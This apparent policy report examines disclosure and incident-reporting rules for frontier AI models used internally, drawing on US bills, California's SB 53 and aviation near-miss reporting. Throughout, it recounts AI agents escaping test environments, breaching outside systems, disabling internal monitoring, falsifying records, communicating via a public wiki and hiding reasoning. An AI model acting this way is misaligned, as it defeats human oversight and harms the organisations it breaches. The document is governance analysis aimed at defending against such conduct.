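An answer to the last question would be the most useful addition to what companies already publish. If a model writes most of the code for its successor, outsiders need to know whether people are checking that code. A high percentage of reviewed code could still be misleading if reviewers approve changes after a quick look, so the question also covers how the review is done.

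The list omits two things that outsiders would find valuable. It leaves out the date internal use began, because Charnock and colleagues gave the length of a deployment lower priority. They also discuss the value of reporting incidents, but the list includes no direct request for recent ones.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a new section in system cards, because a system card would miss work unrelated to the model being released. The main difficulty with their proposal is verifying what companies report. They argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because published frameworks leave a written record, but nobody can use a record of general promises to detect a false statement about a model that only the company can examine. They accept that confirming much of a company's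 report would require outside access.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues ask for many of the same facts but require the company to use them in a safety case. The company must deal separately with misbehaving models and malicious insiders. For each threat, it considers:

- **means**, or whether the model or person has the ability to cause serious harm without detection;
- **motive**, or whether the model or person is inclined to cause it;
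- **opportunity**, or whether access, permissions and weak monitoring would allow it.

A model can cause serious harm only if it is capable enough, has a motive, and gets past safeguards, so in principle a company could show that its internal use was safe by ruling out any one of these. Delaney and colleagues want evidence on all three because any single argument may fail. The argument that a model isn't capable enough will weaken as models improve, and the argument that safeguards would stop it depends on regularly attacking them to see whether they hold. Delaney and colleagues expect the argument about motive to matter most in the long run, although it is hard to test because models sometimes pretend to be aligned.

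The template also sets rules for the argument itself. A company should present the strongest objections to its own conclusion and acknowledge what it doesn't know. If it leaves out any of the suggested evidence, it should explain why, since readers otherwise couldn't tell whether a test was irrelevant or its result was unfavourable. These rules address the kind of weakness that METR found in Anthropic's February report.

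The standard for acceptable safety is more questionable. A company has to argue that its internal use poses no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools. This keeps the report focused on what is different about the internal model, but as released models become more dangerous, it would allow more dangerous internal ones. Charnock and colleagues warn of a similar problem when companies justify their practices by pointing to competitors with weaker ones.

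The insider-threat section, which is mainly for regulators, would cover how the company vets staff, how many people can use each version of a model, how it monitors them, and any security violations. When deciding what to redact from the public summary on AI misbehaviour, the company should also consider that a misbehaving AI system might read the summary and learn how to avoid its monitors.

### The template applied to Mythos Preview

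Mythos Preview is a good test of the template because Anthropic has published so much about it. The entries below come from its system card and from the Anthropic documents that the two proposals cite. The last column lists information missing from the passages used for those entries. Anthropic may have published some of it elsewhere or given it to officials in confidence.

| Threat and factor | What is public | What stays blank |
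|---|---|---|
| AI misbehaviour: means | It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software. Staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic tested for deliberate underperformance. | How many software tasks it could complete in Anthropic's own codebase; how much computing went to experiments that AI designed |
| AI misbehaviour: motive | Anthropic tried to get it to steal its own weights, studied its internal workings and described misbehaviour during internal use. | A complete record of incidents, including minor ones |
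| AI misbehaviour: opportunity | Staff used it widely for coding and other agentic work. They often gave it wider permissions than earlier models and checked on it less. | Its exact permissions; how much of its code went into use without human review; how often monitors missed bad behaviour |
| Insider threat: means | Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version gave people more help with virology than Opus 4.6 did. | How reliably the version that staff normally used refused harmful requests from them |
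| Insider threat: motive | Nothing specific to this model | Staff vetting; security violations; the number of people flagged as risks |
| Insider threat: opportunity | In its February risk report, Anthropic admitted that it could not yet defend against sophisticated insiders. | How many people had access, including to helpful-only versions; how Anthropic logged and monitored their use |

Another entry is public but hard to interpret. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic accidentally trained Mythos Preview against its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Such training could teach a model to hide suspicious reasoning, which would make misbehaviour harder to detect. Anthropic says it is uncertain how much this affected the final model. The template calls for disclosing this kind of uncertainty, but the uncertainty leaves outsiders unable to judge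 how much to trust the company's other evidence about motive.

The blanks under insider threat are mostly deliberate, because Delaney and colleagues would keep that information from the public. The lack of information about the model's opportunity to misbehave is more serious. Without details of its permissions, outsiders can't tell how much damage it could have done. Anthropic could publish some of the missing figures, such as the share of code that went into use without human review, with little benefit to an attacker.

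Timing matters more than any single entry. Under the template's 14-day deadline, a regulator would have received a full report by 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic published the system card.

A disclosure for OpenAI's internal-only prototype would have many more blanks. There is plenty of public evidence about its tendency to misbehave, but mainly because its agents broke into Hugging Face and outside investigators then read the transcripts.

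## What changes to the law have been proposed?

Several proposals would make companies report dangerous behaviour by unreleased models even when nobody has been hurt. Existing state laws require this only for some cases of deception. None of the proposals below had become law by early December 2026, and the bills in Congress will lapse unless they pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

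| Proposal | What would trigger disclosure | Internal use covered? | Who would receive it | Penalty or other power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to SB 53 (OpenAI) | Signs that a model could break into another organisation's systems and compromise confidential information | Yes, in training and evaluation | Probably Cal OES | No new penalty reported; SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation | OpenAI made the request in August 2026 |
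| AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 (Rep. Moran) | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, theft of weights, some near misses | Yes | Commerce Department | Up to $2 million a day | Went to a House committee in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Reps. Obernolte and Trahan) | Four kinds of incident, three of which require no injury or damage | Yes | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Emergency orders when a catastrophe is imminent | Went to two House committees in July 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |
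| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Sens. Hawley and Blumenthal) | A request from the Energy Department | Arguably, but the ban that enforces it applies only to release | Energy Department | Ban on deployment | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Duty of care (Sens. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | A request from the commerce secretary | Unsettled | Commerce Department | Power to seek to block a release | Senators were negotiating in September 2026 |

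### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data, according to The Next Web. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

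SB 53 already applies to unreleased models, so the proposal would mainly change what developers have to look for. OpenAI's wording covers the Hugging Face breach, because the agents got past another company's security and downloaded private code. The word "could" might also cover some failed attempts. But the wording leaves out failures that affect only the developer, such as the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own system in early July. It probably also leaves out the German wiki incident, since the agents filled a public website with messages and did not obviously compromise anything confidential.

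According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI wanted California's law to require monitoring as well as reporting. If legislators added a duty to monitor without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, developers would discover more failures but would not have to report most of them to the state.

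OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported at the time that it might be too late. An amendment that missed that session would need a new bill in the next one, which opens on 7 December. SB 53's annual review is unlikely to produce the change by itself, because the Legislature told the Department of Technology to review which models and developers the law covers, but not what counts as an incident. In New York, the new state office can write rules, but they can't change the statute's definition.

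### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June. He is almost certainly the unnamed sponsor quoted in a September Reuters explainer, republished by CNA, as calling a federal bill a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The Act matches the explainer's description of that bill, and PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that Moran presented the Act as an early-warning mechanism.

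Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have 180 days to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A designated developer would then have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of the following had occurred:

- a model behaved as if it was trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
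- someone gained access to the model's weights or made a credible attempt to steal them, or the model tried to copy them out by itself;
- a model had capabilities that could seriously help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction;
- a model showed, "when unprompted", that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research, with possible serious effects on security or safety;
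- one of these dangers was likely to materialise and pose a serious risk, and only luck or someone else's actions prevented it.

None of these triggers depends on whether the model has been released. The bill has an exception for evaluations, but it is narrower than SB 53's. It applies only if an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was its only cause, the model is not in "production deployment", and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. OpenAI could hardly have used this exception for the Hugging Face breach, because it had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to make agents escape.

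Under the seven-day limit, the government could have become involved before or during the attack. Staff found the takeover on 5 July. If Commerce had designated the model involved, OpenAI would have had to report the takeover by 12 July, the second day of the attack. In late May, staff had also seen agents reaching the internet without permission, and a report within a week would have arrived more than a month before the attack.

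The duty to report capabilities could require disclosure even earlier. Suppose Anthropic had already realised on 24 February, when staff began using Mythos Preview, that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software. Anthropic's report would have been due by 3 March, five weeks before the public announcement.

The trigger for automated research is weaker. Staff normally ask a model to write code or run an experiment, so a company could argue that its models had not acted "unprompted", even if they had automated a great deal of research.

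Moran's proposal would give companies considerable protection in return for their reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty, and prosecutors and victims could rely on evidence they obtained independently. The reports would be exempt from public-records laws, but the Commerce Department would have to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if a report revealed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

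The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A company that reported an incident ten weeks after the deadline could owe up to $140 million.

LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor when the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, support the bill. A more modest House bill would create only a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

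### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes much of its wording from SB 53 but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control of the model, would count. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online post about the bill.

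Under the bill, the Hugging Face breach would count as a loss of control, so nobody would have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or shown a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might also have had to report the more than 80 occasions on which it admitted losing control of its agents. But the bill does not define loss of control. A broad reading might cover an agent that ignored one instruction, and the government could receive many trivial reports. Companies would probably choose a narrower reading.

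Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would also have to publish a framework that explains how they decide whether to deploy a model and "whether to internally utilize such model". This wording would avoid the dispute about what "extensively" means in SB 53, which refers only to extensive internal use. But the FRONTIER Act omits SB 53's separate requirement to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Commerce could restore that requirement because it would set minimum standards for the frameworks, which Cal OES has no power to do in California.

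The bill keeps SB 53's definition of deployment as giving access to a third party, so duties that begin with deployment would still not apply to a purely internal model. It also changes the definition of a large developer to one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. This would include some young companies that fall below SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue in a single year. But a company must meet both tests, so Safe Superintelligence could still be exempt if it spent billions and had no revenue.

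Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their frameworks. The very largest would also need a government-licensed organisation to assess whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test would apply to models "made available or used" in commerce. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that a present or impending catastrophic risk would be grounds for emergency orders.

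Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The disclosures and audits could give the government regular information about one of the most important internal uses of AI, even when no incident has occurred. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text by 29 November.

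### Requests for evidence and powers to intervene

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Hawley and Blumenthal, would let the Energy Department request a developer's code, data and model weights even if no incident has occurred. Evaluators would look for signs that a model might scheme against its developers or escape their control.

Kwon and Casper think this duty arguably covers internal research, because it applies to companies developing advanced systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", whether or not they deploy them. But the bill's ban on deployment does not cover internal use, so they warn that a company could break the law for years with a powerful internal system, and nobody outside would know unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

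In September, Senate negotiators discussed another approach, a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test a company's products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators included John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks.

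*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also considered letting the government block models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The power to block a release would not affect a model the company never planned to release, although a duty to prevent harm could cover a model used only by staff. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", so it was unclear how much evidence about internal use a company would have to provide.

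A power to shut down models would suit internal use better. Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed one in the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require top AI companies to report incidents and to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their most powerful systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

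OpenAI also wants a national law. In August, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for one with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. He expected action in early 2027, when the new Congress begins. Until then, OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard.

### Prospects in the new Congress

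Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all agreed on a bill, they would normally need four Republican senators to end debate and 11 to override a veto. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, arguing that existing powers were adequate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes opportunities for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

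Incident reporting rules may be easier to pass than others because the Trump administration declared in October that companies must report incidents. Moran also co-chairs a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write and advance AI bills.

### How federal law could remove the state duties

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject even without a direct conflict. Both are called pre-emption, and the California Legislature wrote SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

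Attempts to pre-empt state AI laws have so far failed or stopped short of legislation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from receiving some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes these moves and a March 2026 White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

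In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that state laws like Colorado's AI Act give way where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president can't repeal a state law by executive order either, so the administration would have to persuade a court that an existing federal law or the Constitution overrides SB 53.

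The administration can also discourage states from passing such laws. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

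Congress poses the greater threat to the state duties. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Their narrower FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The Senate negotiators also considered stopping states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

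The FRONTIER Act's restriction covers most of what states now require about internal models. The word "new" might exempt existing duties, but the restriction could still prevent California from adopting OpenAI's amendments. If a court read the restriction more broadly, California could lose its internal-use summaries. State officials would then receive fewer regular reports, unless the federal law required similar ones.

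Trahan's November outline would avoid most of this by setting a minimum standard, or floor. State laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force, and weaker ones would be overridden. But someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws provision by provision or as a whole. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than a 72-hour federal one, while its internal-use summary might go further than anything in the federal law. California could keep the summary and lose the deadline if a court compared each provision separately, but it might keep or lose both if the court compared the laws as a whole.

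### California's option to accept federal reports

Even without pre-emption, California can accept federal incident reporting in place of its own. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The federal standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but they don't have to require reports to California.

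A developer that wants to use this option must tell Cal OES. The developer then satisfies California's incident-reporting rules by following the federal ones, and breaking the federal rules also violates SB 53. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standards no longer qualify. The option does not affect the internal-use summary requirement, because that requirement is in a different section of SB 53.

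Guidance documents can qualify, so a voluntary federal standard could become binding on a developer that chose to follow it. For example, the reporting process that the White House's Super Intelligence Force is designing might qualify if officials published standards at least as strict as California's.

Moran's bill would probably be strict enough, since it has a shorter deadline and much broader triggers, although only designated developers could use it. But California might then learn less about incidents than it does now. The bill lets Commerce share reports with other federal agencies but doesn't provide for sharing them with states. Cal OES could therefore find it hard to tell whether a developer had followed the federal rules, even though breaking them would violate California law. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports.

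## Should incident reporting be extended to internal use?

State law already covers incidents that involve internal use, and California's reporting form must include a question about it. People still disagree on whether developers should report failures that have not yet caused grave harm, and whether they should report regularly and in more detail on unreleased models.

California may soon strengthen its incident reporting rules. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for wider incident reporting and for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic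 releases*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. But the recommendations are not yet a bill, and legislators do not return to Sacramento until 7 December.

### The case for reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena argue that officials usually need a report before they can judge how dangerous an incident was. Their questions about the Hugging Face breach include how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had, whether staff had seen similar behaviour before, and how quickly OpenAI told the organisations affected. California's form does not have to include any of these questions.

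Most kinds of critical safety incident qualify only after they cause injury or enormous damage, which officials would usually hear about anyway. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on what would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but a report could be required without either.

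Companies have a reason to delay voluntary disclosure because it attracts scrutiny. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two slow disclosures. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test at an outside laboratory, and Google told the public almost two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

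Companies are also reluctant to report if they think their competitors won't. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the main obstacles to a voluntary system. A legal duty would reduce the problem, because every developer would have to report the same kinds of event.

Other developers can learn from a report too. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Anthropic's disclosure that month fits this account, since the tests involved dated back to April. If a laboratory had reported its first such failure in the spring, others might have checked their own test environments before the summer.

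These arguments apply most strongly to near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have caused harm but didn't. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants governments to collect incident reports partly as early warnings of larger harms. Public databases are poor at providing such warnings. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from deployed systems.

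Even a good incident-reporting system would miss a model that can do most of a laboratory's research and never misbehaves, though governments would still want to know about it. Arnold and Llerena also support regular reports because they expect the gap between internal and public models to grow. Stix and colleagues propose that companies prepare a system card before internal use begins and share it with selected government agencies. The California recommendations call for developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

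### Volume, secrecy and state expertise

Officials could receive so many trivial reports that they overlook the serious ones. Cal OES has said that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That describes the present law fairly, but it isn't an argument against a somewhat wider one. The state also consulted Cal OES on the November recommendations. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring brief reports for a broad range of events and longer ones only for the most serious. They would also give an agency limited power to revise the list of reportable events by rule, so that it could drop events once experts understood them well. Cal OES currently has no such power.

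The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made a related objection to SB 53 in 2025, saying developers would spend time and money on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). The objection is weaker now that agents have broken into several real organisations. But no AI incident has come close to a catastrophe, so officials still have to guess which small failures could lead to one.

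Reports can also leak. A competitor might learn about a new training method, or an attacker about a weakness the company has not yet fixed. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving the government more detail than other developers. Reports to other developers would describe the dangerous behaviour, but only the government would see the model's design, training methods and data. Developers would have to contribute reports of their own to receive those of others.

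This would protect trade secrets better than it would protect security. If a model gets around its monitors, other developers most need to know how, and an attacker would want to know too. The government could withhold those details until companies had fixed the weakness, but someone might still steal them from the government. But keeping every report secret indefinitely would go too far. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, raised many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach because they could discuss it in public.

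A more practical objection is that state officials, especially at a disaster-response agency like Cal OES, may not understand the reports they receive. Arnold and Llerena accept that reports have little value if they stay in a state agency with limited authority. So they want states to share information with governors, legislatures and the federal government, and they find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments. They also note that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share information with non-EU countries under confidentiality agreements.

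Kolt and colleagues say a recipient of incident reports needs secure systems, technical expertise, the legal power to respond, and independence. No American agency clearly has all four. The federal testing centre has more relevant expertise than Cal OES but can't compel companies to cooperate. The lack of a strong recipient is a good reason to fund one and to limit how much detail companies send at first, but a weaker reason to collect nothing, because officials are unlikely to develop expertise if they never hear about incidents.

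### The incentive to skip assessments

A badly designed reporting duty can make companies less careful. Kolt and colleagues warn that some developers may avoid rigorous safety tests if they have to disclose the results. SB 53 creates this incentive. The summary it requires covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

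Suppose two developers give their staff equally capable models. One tests whether its model can disable the company's monitoring, finds that it can, and has to summarise the result for Cal OES. The other never runs the test, so it has nothing to summarise. Unless it promised the test in its framework, it has probably complied with the law, and it has also avoided creating a document that the attorney general could later subpoena.

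Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for the assessment itself. A state could require every large developer to test for certain dangerous abilities before giving a model wide access to internal systems, and to report the results whatever they were. Developers could then no longer reduce their paperwork by skipping a test, because skipping it would be illegal. Delaney and colleagues' proposed template could be a starting point, because it already includes an explanation of any evidence the company leaves out. But a fixed list of tests would soon become outdated, so the agency would need the power to revise it.

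Regular deadlines would also help with rushed assessments. METR has argued that companies have an incentive to rush when assessments are due just before a release. With a report due every quarter, a company could start earlier and would not have to delay a launch to finish.

Incident reporting gives companies a reason not to monitor their agents closely, since a company that monitors poorly may find little to report. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring, which would partly fix this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance research organisation, recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. Investigators could then work out what a company had missed. Agents falsified some of their own records in July, so a preservation rule would work best if companies had to keep a copy that agents couldn't change.

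### Would wider reporting favour the largest companies?

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and a year later asked California to strengthen it. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI software company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could create a "moat" around established companies. Smaller developers would have to pay for staff, technology and internal committees that a company like OpenAI already has. OpenAI had made a similar argument about compliance costs to Newsom in 2025, writing that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

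Most of the burden on companies comes from security and monitoring. OpenAI says its stronger safeguards have required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Once a company knows about an incident, writing a short report takes little work by comparison. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to file one, even if it has little revenue.

OpenAI may have several motives for its request. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that it could help OpenAI convince regulators and investors that it takes safety seriously after the breach. OpenAI also asked California to focus on break-ins at other organisations, which it had already had to explain publicly, rather than on failures that stay inside the company. Kimura accepts that stricter rules could protect OpenAI's position and still be necessary for safety. Legislators can reduce the advantage to incumbents by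 requiring reports from every frontier developer and limiting the expensive monitoring and audit duties to the largest.

Matias and Zhang raise the opposite concern, that rules for frontier developers cover too little. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself between devices, and that the worm adapted as it spread. Frontier developers might never learn of such an attack. This is a good argument for also collecting reports from other sources, but it doesn't make information about internal models less useful.

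### Should states leave this to the federal government?

Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that AI regulation belongs at the federal level. He wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the Hugging Face breach. National security concerns partly support his argument, since a state emergency agency can do little about a foreign government stealing model weights. Separate state rules can also require a company to file several reports on one incident, with different deadlines.

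Arnold and Llerena agree that the federal government will often have the central role when incidents threaten national security. But there is no general federal reporting law yet, and Congress may not pass one soon, which makes the case for a single federal system much weaker for now. In the meantime, states can collect reports and pass the important ones to the federal government. If a suitable federal system appears, Cal OES can accept it in place of California's own, which would avoid duplicate reports.

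States' experience with reporting might also inform a federal law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Reporting rules are a fairly safe way to act early, because they produce evidence and a state can drop a reporting category that turns out to be useless.

### What aviation learned from near misses

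On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and nearly hit the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. If a pilot unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty, unless a crime or an accident was involved. NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and has issued thousands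 of alerts based on them.

Aviation also has a mandatory system. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain events, such as an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. They have to file a full report on such an incident only if the board asks for one.

This experience answers some of the objections to wider AI reporting. A large industry can report near misses for decades without overwhelming the people who read the reports, and people will admit mistakes to a recipient who can't punish them. The mandatory list also shows that regulators can define some dangerous events without waiting for an injury.

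However, the NASA system depends on individuals reporting voluntarily, while the proposals for AI would mostly require reports from companies. A pilot may worry about losing a licence, while a company worries about lawsuits, competitors and its share price. Anonymity is also harder to protect when there are only a few frontier developers. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to identify a developer from the tests it describes.

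NASA also warns against using its reports to estimate how often a problem occurs, because not everyone reports. A rise in reported AI incidents could mean that models had become more dangerous or that companies had become more candid. Flying has become much safer since 1976 for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from near-miss reports.

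The closest match to aviation's voluntary system would be a confidential channel for AI company staff. Contractors and ordinary engineers often see failures first, but SB 53's whistleblower protections cover few of them. According to CalMatters, the November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. The state could go further and let any of them report a near miss to an independent body, even if no law was broken.

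*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) supports combining different kinds of reporting. The kinds listed by their research centre, CSET, include "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists or watchdog groups. Outside researchers and Reuters uncovered the German wiki case this way.

### Three triggers applied to four incidents

The choice of trigger matters most because it determines which events companies have to report. The table compares the present definition with two simpler ones. One would require a developer to report whenever its model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system. The other would require it to report any serious failure of the controls that contain or monitor a model inside the company.

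| 2026 incident | Present state definition | Unauthorised access to an outside system | Serious failure of internal controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably not | Yes | Yes, possibly from 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal system |
| Unreleased OpenAI model posts its results on GitHub | Probably not | No, if it used an ordinary account | Debatable, because it disobeyed an instruction but may not have broken through any barrier |
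| OpenAI agents exchange messages on a German wiki | Probably not | Debatable, because a wiki invites outsiders to edit it | Yes, if the agents were supposed to be offline or unable to communicate |
| Agents inside OpenAI are able to disable monitoring | Possibly, if they used deception and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe | No | Yes |
| Likely number of reports | Very few | Perhaps dozens a year | Perhaps hundreds a year |
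| Main cost | Officials learn little before a disaster | Officials miss failures that stay inside the company | Companies and officials have to decide what is "serious" |

The present definition costs companies almost nothing, but Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met it.

A rule on outside access would be much easier to apply because no one would have to interpret a model's intentions. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and Gemini's break-ins at three companies. The governor's office refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, few enough for even a small office to handle. But the rule would have added little in the Hugging Face case, because a 48-hour deadline would have made the report due on 22 July, a day after OpenAI told the public. The rule would be most useful when a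 company would otherwise have kept quiet.

A rule on internal controls could provide a warning. If the company had been required to report the 5 July takeover within 48 hours, the report would have been due on 7 July, the day the tests resumed and four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Officials might not have understood the report's importance, and Cal OES has no power to stop a test, but someone outside the company could have asked why the tests were continuing.

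This rule would also produce the most reports. If the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has admitted all happened in one year, and four other developers each had as many, the state would receive about 400 reports a year. If each report took a full working day to handle, that would occupy about two employees. This estimate is rough because nobody knows how many failures other companies have had. A broad definition could also produce far more reports.

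A narrower definition would avoid many disputes. A state could limit "serious" failures to cases in which a model reached a network it was supposed to be cut off from, disabled monitoring, or gained unauthorized powers over a system. The GitHub post would probably not count, but the July takeover and the disabled monitoring would. The state could combine this rule with the one on outside access, since each covers cases the other misses.

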